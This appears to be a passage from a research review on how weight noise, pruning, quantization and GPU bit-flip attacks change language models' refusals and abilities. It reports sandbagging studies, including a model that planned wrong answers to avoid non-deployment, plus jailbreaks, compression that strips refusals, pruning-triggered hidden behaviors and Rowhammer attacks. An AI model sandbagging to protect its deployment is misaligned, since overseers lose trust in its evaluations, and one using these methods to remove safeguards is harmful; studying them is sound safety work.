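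Other researchers had found a single direction in the activations that largely controls whether a model refuses. To see whether noise was cancelling that signal, Korznikov and colleagues compared the direction with their 30 most harmful concept vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, close to perpendicular, so those vectors must have interfered with refusal less directly, perhaps by disrupting the steps that recognize a request as harmful. Vectors added to early and middle layers did more harm than those added to late ones, which is consistent with that idea.

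Some evidence suggests that a model can stop refusing without losing what safety training taught it. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how badly six models predicted harmful texts before and after fine-tuning. The results before and after had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995, while the correlations for ordinary texts were much lower. They infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior without erasing it. But a change that affects all the texts equally doesn't alter the correlation, so a model could become more willing to produce every harmful text and the correlation could still be close to 1. The study also concerns fine-tuning, and noise may do more lasting damage.

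### No fixed order of failure

None of these explanations requires refusal to fail first. The Llama 2 model at +0.25 kept refusing after it had begun to make mistakes on a simple sum, and in two of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested, refusal lasted as long as basic ability. Both results are consistent with their nested basins. If the safety basin lies inside the basin of basic abilities, refusal cannot outlast those abilities, but it can outlast mathematics, which has a separate basin.

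Noise can even strengthen refusal. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Vicuna with *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. Some slightly noisy versions of the models resisted these prompts better than the originals did. An attacker may tune a jailbreak to one exact set of weights, so a small change to the weights can make it less effective. Some noisy versions of an older Vicuna model, tested without its system prompt, also refused plain harmful requests more often than the original did.

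Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) turned this effect into a defense in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. Their method adds random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words, and combines the results as the model generates each word of its reply. The noise can protect the model's refusals by disrupting the attacker's wording, provided the model can still understand the request.

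## Random noise that raises test scores

Adding random noise to a model's weights usually lowers its test scores, but researchers have seen it raise them in two situations. When someone has told or trained a model to do badly on a test, noise can disrupt the deliberate mistakes before it harms the model's ability to answer correctly. Even without such instructions or training, some noisy copies of a model score higher than the original. If a small random change to the weights can turn one competent behavior into another, coherent misbehavior after accidental damage becomes more plausible.

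### Models that underperform on purpose

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. For example, a developer might train a model to hide a dangerous ability from regulators. Tice and colleagues proposed that adding random noise to a model's weights could expose sandbagging. The same weights support both the ability and the behavior that conceals it, and the researchers expected the noise to sometimes disrupt the concealment while leaving much of the ability intact, which would raise the score. Noise should do little to raise the score of a model that already performs as well as it can.

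They instructed versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 to answer questions incorrectly, then added a random number to every weight. The tests included MMLU, school science, hazardous knowledge and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The random numbers came from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, rose from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent. If a model's weights are typically about 0.02 away from zero, a σ of 0.01 moves them by about half their size. Tice and colleagues repeated the sweep five times with different noise and calculated:

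improvement ratio = best score at any noise level ÷ score without noise

In all 17 pairs of model and test, the ratio was significantly higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had normal instructions. The same effect appeared in two models fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The last row of the table shows one of these models.

| Model and test | Ratio under normal conditions | Ratio when sandbagging |
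|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Ratios slightly above 1 mean little, because the best of many scores will usually beat a single score by luck. A large ratio can also reflect a low starting score. Phi-3-medium's science score rose tenfold, so the model must have answered fewer than one question in ten correctly before the noise. Guessing on a four-option test earns 25%, so noise that merely reduced the model to guessing would also have raised its score. Incoherence could therefore explain part of the gain on multiple-choice tests, but not the gains on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number and a guess is almost never right.

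Tice and colleagues also found that noise raised the score of a model that nobody had told to fail. They told Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, to do its best on 30 GSM8K problems. The files it read included a note that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well. The model solved 20 problems, and in some of its written reasoning it planned a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Two noisy versions solved all 30 without commenting on the note's incentives. If each problem had an independent two-in-three chance of success, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The noise apparently stopped the model from acting on the note, though perhaps only by making the model overlook it.

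These results resemble lost restraint, since a competent model stopped sandbagging, which a prompt or its training had led it to do. Some chat models with added noise similarly stopped refusing harmful requests. Here too, noise isn't guaranteed to disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the model's abilities. Tice and colleagues warn that harder tests may depend on more fragile abilities, which noise could damage as easily as the sandbagging.

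### A weaker effect in an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found a much smaller effect. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. After the game, the researchers added noise to the two sandbagging models, both built on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. Models that were only instructed to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2.

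The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant, but it was about half the spread of the ratios on sandbagged tasks, so a single ratio is weak evidence about any one model. Noise also tended to raise the same models' scores when the prompt contained the password and sandbagging was not expected.

Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the ratio itself. If a model scores 75% at full strength, its ratio can't get far above 1.25 when it sandbags to 60%, however well the noise works, but can reach 7.5 when it sandbags to 10%. The game's rules required a sandbagging model to underperform by only ten percentage points on at least one task.

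Noise can also help a model that underperforms unintentionally, for instance because the prompt doesn't bring out its full ability. A higher score after noise therefore shows that the model could have done better, but not why it didn't. Taylor and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they trained models on a single correct demonstration, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models but sometimes improved the harmless models as well.

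### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for improvements in ordinary models. They measured *solution density*, the probability that a random change to the weights improves a model's score by at least a chosen margin:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Here θ is the original weights, ε is the noise, s is the test score and m is the margin. If the original model answers 60% of questions correctly and 50 of 1,000 noisy copies answer at least 65% correctly, the density for a margin of five points is 0.05. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, a tenth of the largest used in the sandbagging experiments.

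The models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. As size increased, the share of noisy copies that scored at least as high as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

Those shares include copies that only equaled the original. Even if the noise had no effect, luck in sampling the answers would put roughly half the copies at or above the original's score. The results for the largest model are therefore good evidence that it tolerates this much noise, but weak evidence that the noise improves it. The density of copies that beat the original by larger margins, such as five percentage points, also increased with model size, which supports Gan and Isola more strongly.

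They concluded that the noisy copies were specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. To show this, they ranked 500 copies on seven tests of mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and calculated:

spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings on different tests

A discordance of 0 means the same copies do best on every test, and 1 means a copy's rank on one test is unrelated to its rank on another. Discordance rose steadily with model size. Chance could produce some of this pattern. If all the copies of a large model were equally good, luck alone would determine their rankings, and discordance would be close to 1. In a small model, noise that breaks a copy lowers all its scores together, which reduces discordance.

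Gan and Isola then used the copies in a method called RandOpt, which makes up to 5,000 noisy copies, scores each on 200 practice questions, keeps the best 50 unchanged and gives the answer most of them choose. Evolution strategies also score random changes, but combine all the scores into one adjustment of the weights, according to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026). RandOpt raised Llama 3.1 8B's Countdown accuracy from 10.8% to 63.6%, and across many models and tests it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation.

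An experiment with a much smaller network suggests why pretraining matters. Gan and Isola tested whether noisy copies of the network could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, none came close. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different copies continued the line in different ways, and some fitted it well. A network pretrained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so noise had nothing to improve. At least in this simple case, varied training seems to leave a network a small change away from many different behaviors.

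Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation for the gains in language models. RandOpt raised the GSM8K score of the base version of OLMo 3 7B from 78.5% to 85.0%, and that model's public training data and methods show no sign of deliberate sandbagging. But some of RandOpt's gains came only from better formatting. Gan and Isola compared the original answers of one Qwen2.5 model with the voted answers on 1,319 GSM8K questions. On 19.0% of them, the original answer had the right number in a format that the marking program rejected. On another 12.3%, the original number was wrong and the voted one was right.

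### Similar gains with the weights untouched

Voting can raise accuracy even when no individual voter improves. If each copy is right 60% of the time and the copies make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of 51 is right about 93% of the time. Real copies share many mistakes, so the gain is smaller, but voting could still account for much of RandOpt's results.

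In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested this without changing the model's weights. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The researchers drew a random number for each token and added that same number to the token's score at every step and for every question. One set of numbers might make a model slightly more likely to write "therefore" and less likely to write "so". They treated the model with each set of numbers as one copy, then selected among the copies and had them vote, as RandOpt does.

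They compared this with RandOpt and with a vote among 50 ordinary answers from the original model, which involves no selection:

| Model and test | Original | Weight noise, selection and vote | Output biases, selection and vote | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 81.0% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
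| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chemistry | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

Weight noise and output biases gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 pairs of model and test, and each did better in three of the other six. For the stronger models, voting alone accounts for most of the gain. Selection matters more for weak models, whose ordinary answers are too unreliable for voting to correct.

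The chemistry row shows how a higher score can hide a worse failure. The model has to sort reactions into ten classes, and a program that always names the most common class scores exactly 31.9%. Under slightly different settings, the selected copies of the same model named that class on 76% of the questions. Selection apparently favored copies that gave one answer regardless of the question, much as some flipped bits make a model begin every reply with the same token.

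Dufour and colleagues also examined the selected copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct one at a time. The best gained 11 points at Countdown on the questions used for selection, but only 2.4 on new ones. In a separate comparison on new questions, top copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%. So much of the apparent expertise was luck on the questions used for selection.

Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight noise works mainly by shifting the output scores. A simple linear estimate of those shifts correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token. Adding noise to just one component in the model's first layer also recovered at least 85% of the full gain on Countdown. These results show that the gains don't require a neighborhood full of experts, though Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that experts may still exist there. Their language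 experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured the highest densities of experts in larger models.

### How often noise finds a particular behavior

Individual copies can sometimes improve without a vote. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search in 18 models. For each model and task, they made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, picked the 20 that scored highest on 32 items, and retested them on 64 new items. They called a copy an expert only if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least ten percentage points on the new items.

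On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, a fifth of the retested copies qualified, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and 12% for Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model that may have had less room for a ten-point gain. In four of the 12 models, the share was 3% or less, which could be due to luck on such a short test.

Gröger and colleagues base their explanation of these gains on a fine-tuning experiment in which they trained one steering vector for each layer and used the same vectors for every input. This raised average accuracy across 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with a standard fine-tuning method. They infer that the original model already has most of the ability it needs and that training mainly pushes it into a state where it uses that ability. If so, random noise would produce an expert when it happens to push the model into the same state.

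If the account is right, random noise should produce a behavior more often when a wider range of pushes produces it. To measure that range, Gröger and colleagues stretched, shrank and rotated the trained push and recorded how far they could go before it lost half its effect. They did this for nine behaviors, including answering in French, writing in bullet points and copying the input. Random noise produced an expert in 17% of cases in the quarter with the widest ranges and in none in the quarter with the narrowest.

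Other measurements fit this account less well. The GSM8K experts changed the activations in a direction about 77° from the trained push (a cosine similarity of 0.23). For the nine behaviors, half of the effect had typically disappeared by 50°. However, the experts and the trained model solved 1.36 times as many of the same extra problems as chance would predict, so the two kinds of change partly overlap.

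Three of the nine behaviors changed the character or language of the replies: speaking like a pirate, acting as a grumpy critic and answering in French. Noise produced no experts in these three behaviors in any of the 18 models, even though the researchers were selecting for them. It did produce experts in simpler behaviors, such as copying the input or using bullet points. A related test used a version of OLMo 2 from partway through its pretraining. Trained pushes made it answer in 38 to 41 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while random pushes of the same size produced none. These tests looked for new personas and languages rather than new aims, but they are the closest available, and they suggest that random changes seldom give a model a specific new character.

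### Selection and accidental damage

Small random changes to a trained model's weights can produce other competent behavior, but researchers found the best examples by scoring hundreds or thousands of altered copies and discarding the rest. A hardware fault involves no such selection. Solution density is more informative about accidents because it counts every copy. It suggests that light noise usually does little harm to a large model's math performance but often harms a small model's.

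None of these studies measured whether noise changed a model's goals. They tested skills such as mathematics, science and programming, as well as the style of replies. The hazardous-knowledge test that Tice and colleagues used measures what a model knows about weapons, not whether it would help someone build one. A model with added noise that solved more mathematics problems could also have begun to mislead its users without any effect on its test score.

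## Pruning, compression and removal of parts tied to refusal

Developers often remove or round off many of a model's weights so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. This changes far more weights than a typical hardware fault does, but the better compression tools are designed to preserve the model's ordinary output. They rarely take refusals into account. As this would suggest, some compressed models stay competent but no longer refuse. Many others lose ability first, or lose ability and refusal together.

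### How a tool decides what to remove

*Pruning* sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. It can go badly wrong in language models, because a small weight matters a great deal if it multiplies a large input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Wanda that takes the input into account:

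Wanda score = size of the weight × size of its usual input

The tool measures the inputs on a sample of ordinary text, then compares the weights that feed the same output. Suppose it must remove two of four such weights:

| Weight | Usual input | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | keeps | keeps |
| −0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | keeps | removes |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | removes | removes |
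| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 | removes | keeps |

With these inputs, the intact output is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.5. Magnitude pruning reduces it to 0.2, while Wanda changes it only to 2.8. The large input in the last row is realistic, because in language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few activations are roughly 100 times larger than the rest. The super weights described earlier help create some of them.

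### How much a model can lose

When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed half the weights of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with the Wanda pruning method and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The 65-billion-weight version lost only 0.3 points with Wanda.

The decline is sometimes abrupt. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning left Llama 3.1 405B with a perplexity of 40 when it removed half the weights and 11,215 when it removed 65%. Wanda, another pruning method, left it with 2.75 and 5.64 at the same levels, so the collapse came from which weights magnitude pruning removed.

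Pruning also destroys some abilities long before others. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes test scores for several ordinary models after pruning. When magnitude pruning removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 71.8% to 51.3%, about twice the score expected from guessing. Its score fell from 80.1% to zero on school mathematics and from 68.9% to zero on programming.

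Removing whole layers can also harm some abilities more than others. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that a model can lose a substantial fraction of its deepest layers with little effect on question-answering tests. But *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports zero accuracy on school mathematics and programming after changes to the number of layers, which is why its experiments relied on multiple-choice tests. The studies are not directly comparable, partly because the first used a little fine-tuning to "heal" its models. Even so, a steady multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can still reason through several steps.

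### Self-repair

If many layers contribute independently to a language model's running totals, removing one changes the totals only slightly. In *self-repair*, later layers also change their own contributions, and these changes compensate for the missing layer.

Suppose three layers add 5, 3 and 1 units of support for the answer "Paris", for a total of 9. Disabling the first layer would leave 4 units if the other layers stayed the same. If the last layer responds by adding 4 units instead of 1, the total is 7, and the experimenter measures a loss of only 2 units after disabling a layer that normally contributes 5.

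Self-repair can happen without further training. A later layer may supply the answer only when the running totals do not already contain it. The rescaling step before each layer can also help, because removing a large output makes the totals smaller, and rescaling then magnifies what is left. Self-repair makes it harder to find which components produce a behavior. A model may keep refusing after it loses a component that normally helps it refuse, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the component had nothing to do with refusal.

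### Refusal after pruning

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* also measured how often the pruned models complied with harmful requests. A language model rated how fully each reply carried out the request, so gibberish should not have counted as compliance. Each cell below gives the harmful-compliance rate, then the average score on five tests of ability. All the pruned models had lost half their weights. In the "fixed pattern" version, the tool had to remove two of every four neighboring weights, which suits some chips but limits which weights can be removed.

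| Model | Intact | Wanda | Wanda, fixed pattern | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% / 71.2% | 22.0% / 57.0% | 29.0% / 37.6% | 5.7% / 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% / 67.3% | 16.3% / 44.8% | 29.3% / 22.1% | 4.7% / 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% / 58.2% | 53.3% / 47.2% | 70.0% / 32.2% | 33.3% / 42.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% / 63.3% | 3.7% / 51.5% | 21.7% / 36.1% | 4.0% / 40.7% |
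| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% / 70.3% | 1.7% / 62.3% | 6.0% / 47.5% | 0.3% / 56.6% |

None of these models kept its ability while losing its refusals. Wanda pruning lowered ability by 8 to 12 points in OLMo and Gemma before their refusals changed much. In Qwen, Llama and Mistral, ability and refusal declined together. Removing only a fifth of the weights changed the compliance rate by less than two points in every model.

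Magnitude pruning made three of the models comply less often than when intact. Qwen and Llama could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems, so they were probably too broken to help anyone, rather than safer. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) found in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* that heavy pruning lowered toxicity scores, but they suspect that the text had simply become flatter and less coherent.

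The models pruned in a fixed pattern also refused harmless requests more often. For example, OLMo's refusal rate on them rose from 2.5% to 6.9%. A model that complies with more harmful requests and refuses more harmless ones has become worse at telling the two apart, which is closer to incoherence than to a loss of restraint alone.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that magnitude pruning had the opposite effect. When they removed half the weights of Llama 2, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 16% to 60%. But they counted responses without refusal phrases as compliant, so part of that rise may be gibberish. They also used an older model, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference between the results.

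Their experiment with Wanda is more informative because they varied the sample text used to select which weights to keep. They pruned one version of each model using ordinary instructions, with safety-related prompts removed, and another using harmful requests followed by refusals. They then tested both versions on harmful requests combined with text designed to defeat refusals. Llama 2 complied with 9% of these requests when intact, 24% after pruning with ordinary instructions and 13% after pruning with refusals. The rates for Llama 3 were 1%, 13% and 4%. The Llama 2 version pruned with refusals scored lower on a science test than the one pruned with ordinary instructions, at 36.0% compared with 40.5%. Pruning can evidently weaken refusals because the sample text doesn't include any.

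### Refusal after rounding

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.023 becomes 0.02, and every weight moves by up to 0.005. Unlike pruning, quantization keeps most weights close to their original values. It can greatly reduce a model's refusals while leaving it fluent.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights, with more precise versions of the same models. In nine of the quantized versions, the quality of ordinary answers improved or stayed within two points of the original, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit the damage. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a 1-billion-weight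 Llama 3.2 model fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5.

That rise calls for caution, because rounding is unlikely to have made a small model much more capable, and the main quality score measured how closely the model's text resembled a reference answer. The judge also had to label each reply as refusal or compliance, with no category for nonsense. However, relabeling a large sample with Claude Sonnet 4 did not overturn any of the nine cases. These cases are good evidence that fluent models had stopped refusing, but weaker evidence that the models were as competent as before.

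In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept more of its accuracy on a medical exam after 4-bit rounding than any other model tested, yet it had the largest loss of refusals, 17.8%. *Q-resafe* (2025) similarly found that QLoRA preserved usefulness better than the other methods but harmed safety the most. However, QLoRA combines rounding with fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals on its own.

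Preserving the direction in the activations that largely controls refusal is not enough to keep a model refusing. Chhabra and Khalili had concluded that quantization is safer than pruning because it preserves this direction. In their quantized models, the new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. But in Kadadekar's tests, the similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantized model, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The direction can also move without much loss of refusal. In two pruned versions of Llama 2, it moved about equally far, but one version complied with 17% of plain harmful requests and the other with 60%.

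### Why audits of quantized models disagree

In November 2026, Kaya, in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether refusals suffer from the size of the rounding errors or from their particular pattern. The study used three models with 3 billion to 4 billion weights, and 4-bit rounding affected each one differently:

- Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that Kaya had started for it, with the rate rising from 18.0% to 24.2%.
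- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.
- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then gave the Qwen2.5 and Llama models errors of the same size in other patterns, by shuffling the real errors or replacing them with random noise. Across six versions of each model, the average change was close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, though some versions moved by several points in either direction. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, both models' behavior appeared to shift the opposite way, but neither shift was large enough to rule out chance.

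Even half the real error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often. It barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the drop in compliance. Eight-bit rounding caused no reliable change in any of the models.

These results suggest why audits conflict. Two versions of a model can have the same number of bits per weight but different rounding errors, which can change refusals in different ways. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by nearly 23 points, while Kaya found no significant change with another implementation of AWQ and other prompts. Both found little effect from Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers. Kaya tested only small models, and none of the study's measurements could predict which versions would change.

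### When rounding the activations breaks refusal

Developers often quantize a model's *cache* too, which holds its activations from earlier text. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) did this to eleven models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion weights and counted how many of their refusals turned into compliance. They found every order of failure:

| Model | Bits per cached number | Language ability | Refusals that became compliance |
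|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Perplexity 3% above normal | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | Perplexity rose to 31.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Collapsed along with refusal | 91.8% |

Mistral became less likely to refuse while its language was nearly intact, whereas Llama kept refusing after its language had deteriorated. Gemma behaved normally at 3 bits but collapsed at 2. Qwen-2.5-7B had already collapsed at 6 bits, where its perplexity was 1,803 times the normal level, so much of its apparent compliance may have been incoherent text.

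When quantized to 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. It also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%. The model had lost the ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed this and made the model look merely less restrained.

Xu and colleagues also quantized one layer's cache at a time. In Qwen, damage to the first layer alone reversed 68.8% of refusals, and keeping the first two layers at higher precision prevented nearly all the harm from 4-bit rounding. In Yi, 33 of the 48 layers each affected more than a tenth of refusals. Qwen's language collapsed along with its refusals, so the first layer's large effect doesn't mean that the layer is devoted to safety.

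### The claim of a small, separable part

The best-known evidence that refusal depends on a small part of a model comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024), which looked for weights in a chat model that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. If such weights exist, removing them should end the refusals and leave the model useful.

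They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. After each removal, they measured compliance with 100 harmful requests and average accuracy on six tests of reading, common sense and science. They sent the requests in their usual form, with strings designed to defeat refusals, and with altered sampling settings.

In the smaller model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the harmful-compliance rate to nearly 100% in all three conditions. Average accuracy stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Removing a random 10% of the weights brought accuracy below 50%.

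Wei and colleagues also reduced the *rank* of the model's weight tables. Any table of weights is a sum of simpler tables, each with rows that are all multiples of one pattern, and its rank is the smallest number of simple tables needed. The tables in this model have a rank of 4,096, and they lowered it by less than 100, or about 2.5%. In one case, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and more than 90% in the two attack conditions, while its accuracy was still 58%.

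The result for ranks supports separability better than the result for individual weights does. Three of the six tests offer two choices and the others usually offer four, so guessing would average about 37.5%. A drop from 58% to just above 50% would therefore not be mild, because it would remove more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

Neither measure would reliably detect a loss of fluency. Wei and colleagues counted a reply as compliant if it lacked refusal phrases, and the accuracy tests only compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Some models with a single flipped bit kept part of their multiple-choice accuracy even though they could no longer write a sensible reply. The preserved accuracy makes total collapse unlikely in Wei and colleagues' models, but having a judge read the replies would have provided much stronger evidence.

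The study also found considerable overlap between refusal and general ability. When the researchers removed the weights most important for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The separable part of refusal consists of the weights that remain after excluding these shared ones. A model needs both sets to refuse well, because it has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful.

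Although damage to the small separable part can be enough to end refusals, protecting that part did not preserve them during further training. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests. When Wei and colleagues froze 67% of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, it still complied with 89%. Training apparently weakened refusals by changing the remaining weights.

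### Later evidence on separability

Patel and colleagues found some evidence that certain parts of a model matter more for refusal than others. They pruned 30% of the channels (the inputs to a layer's calculations) in selected layers of three models. Each model refused more jailbreak prompts when they spared the channels most active on harmful requests than when they used a standard pruning method or pruned at random. But those channels may also be needed for ordinary tasks, which this comparison did not test.

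*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) instead removed weights associated with unsafe answers. Removing 3% in one uniform pass made the model somewhat safer but cut its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70. A step-by-step search produced a better balance between safety and usefulness. A small share of the weights can evidently affect safety, but changing safety without a large loss of usefulness requires careful selection of weights, and accidental damage is not selective in this way.

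*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a clean separation. Some proposed defenses assume that safety training changes a model's weights along a few special directions, so developers could filter harmful changes out of later fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then trained the models on either mathematics or harmful answers.

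Changes along those directions had unusually strong effects, but they increased both harmfulness and mathematical ability. In another test, one-fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Filtering out the supposed safety directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, with no selective benefit. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped.

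These findings do not directly contradict those of Wei and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for broad directions specific to safety, while Wei and colleagues looked for a limited set of weights or ranks whose removal harms refusal more than it harms other abilities. A model could have such a set without having any broad directions specific to safety.

The degree of separation may also depend on training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals more robust by teaching it to refuse while gradually pruning the neurons tied to safety. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points across four models. If refusal can survive this process with so little loss in MMLU scores, its dependence on a small part of the network comes from how developers train models and is not inevitable.

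### Lost refusal and a new aim

Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model gains an aim of its own when it loses the restraint of refusing, since the harmful purpose is still the user's. In the best case in the study by Wei and colleagues, the model still chose correct answers on ordinary tests about as often as before. However, none of these studies checked whether the models gave harmful advice in reply to innocent requests.

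The order of training also explains why a damaged model can comply with harmful requests without acquiring a new aim. Instruction training makes models refuse more often, so damage that disrupts refusal is enough to bring back the earlier compliance. In the clinical study, models without instruction training refused 10% to 31% of harmful medical requests, compared with 37% to 75% for models with it.

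Compression can expose a different behavior if the remaining weights already support it. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* shows that someone can plant a behavior in a model that stays hidden until the model is pruned. In that case, the behavior's purpose comes from the person who prepared the weights, and pruning only removes what hid it.

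## Deliberate bit flips that leave a model fluent

Most random bit flips have no visible effect, and the most damaging ones make a language model produce gibberish. Researchers who chose which bits to flip needed 100 or fewer to make models give wrong answers in readable English, or keep writing until the software cut them off. Whether an attacker could do this to a working system depends partly on how well its memory resists tampering.

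### Flipping bits in a real GPU

In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program changes bits in memory that it has no permission to write to. Researchers had studied such attacks on ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, which cloud companies rent out. Their attacker shares the GPU with the victim and runs a program with no special privileges. They could flip eight bits in the part of the memory they tested.

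A single bit flip cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to below 1%, and one fell from 80% to 0.1%. These classifiers sort pictures into 1,000 categories, so giving every picture the same label would also score 0.1%. The flip greatly changed the size of one weight, and the model collapsed much as models had in simulations.

Lin and colleagues ran these attacks with error-correcting memory turned off. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and in July 2025 urged customers to turn error correction on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data center products from seven families. The advice was sound for the attack that existed at the time, because every flip in the study was a single wrong bit, which error correction can repair. On the A6000, error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and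 can slow the GPU by up to 10%.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto used bit flips, with error correction off, to gain read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. They then altered one instruction in an NVIDIA library that does the arithmetic for many AI programs. The accuracy of image classifiers fell from as much as 80% to zero, with a negligible effect on response time, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The weights were intact, so comparing them with a clean copy would not have revealed the attack.

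An attacker with that much access isn't limited to a few bit flips. In principle, they could replace the whole model with one trained for their own purposes, and that model's coherence would depend on its training.

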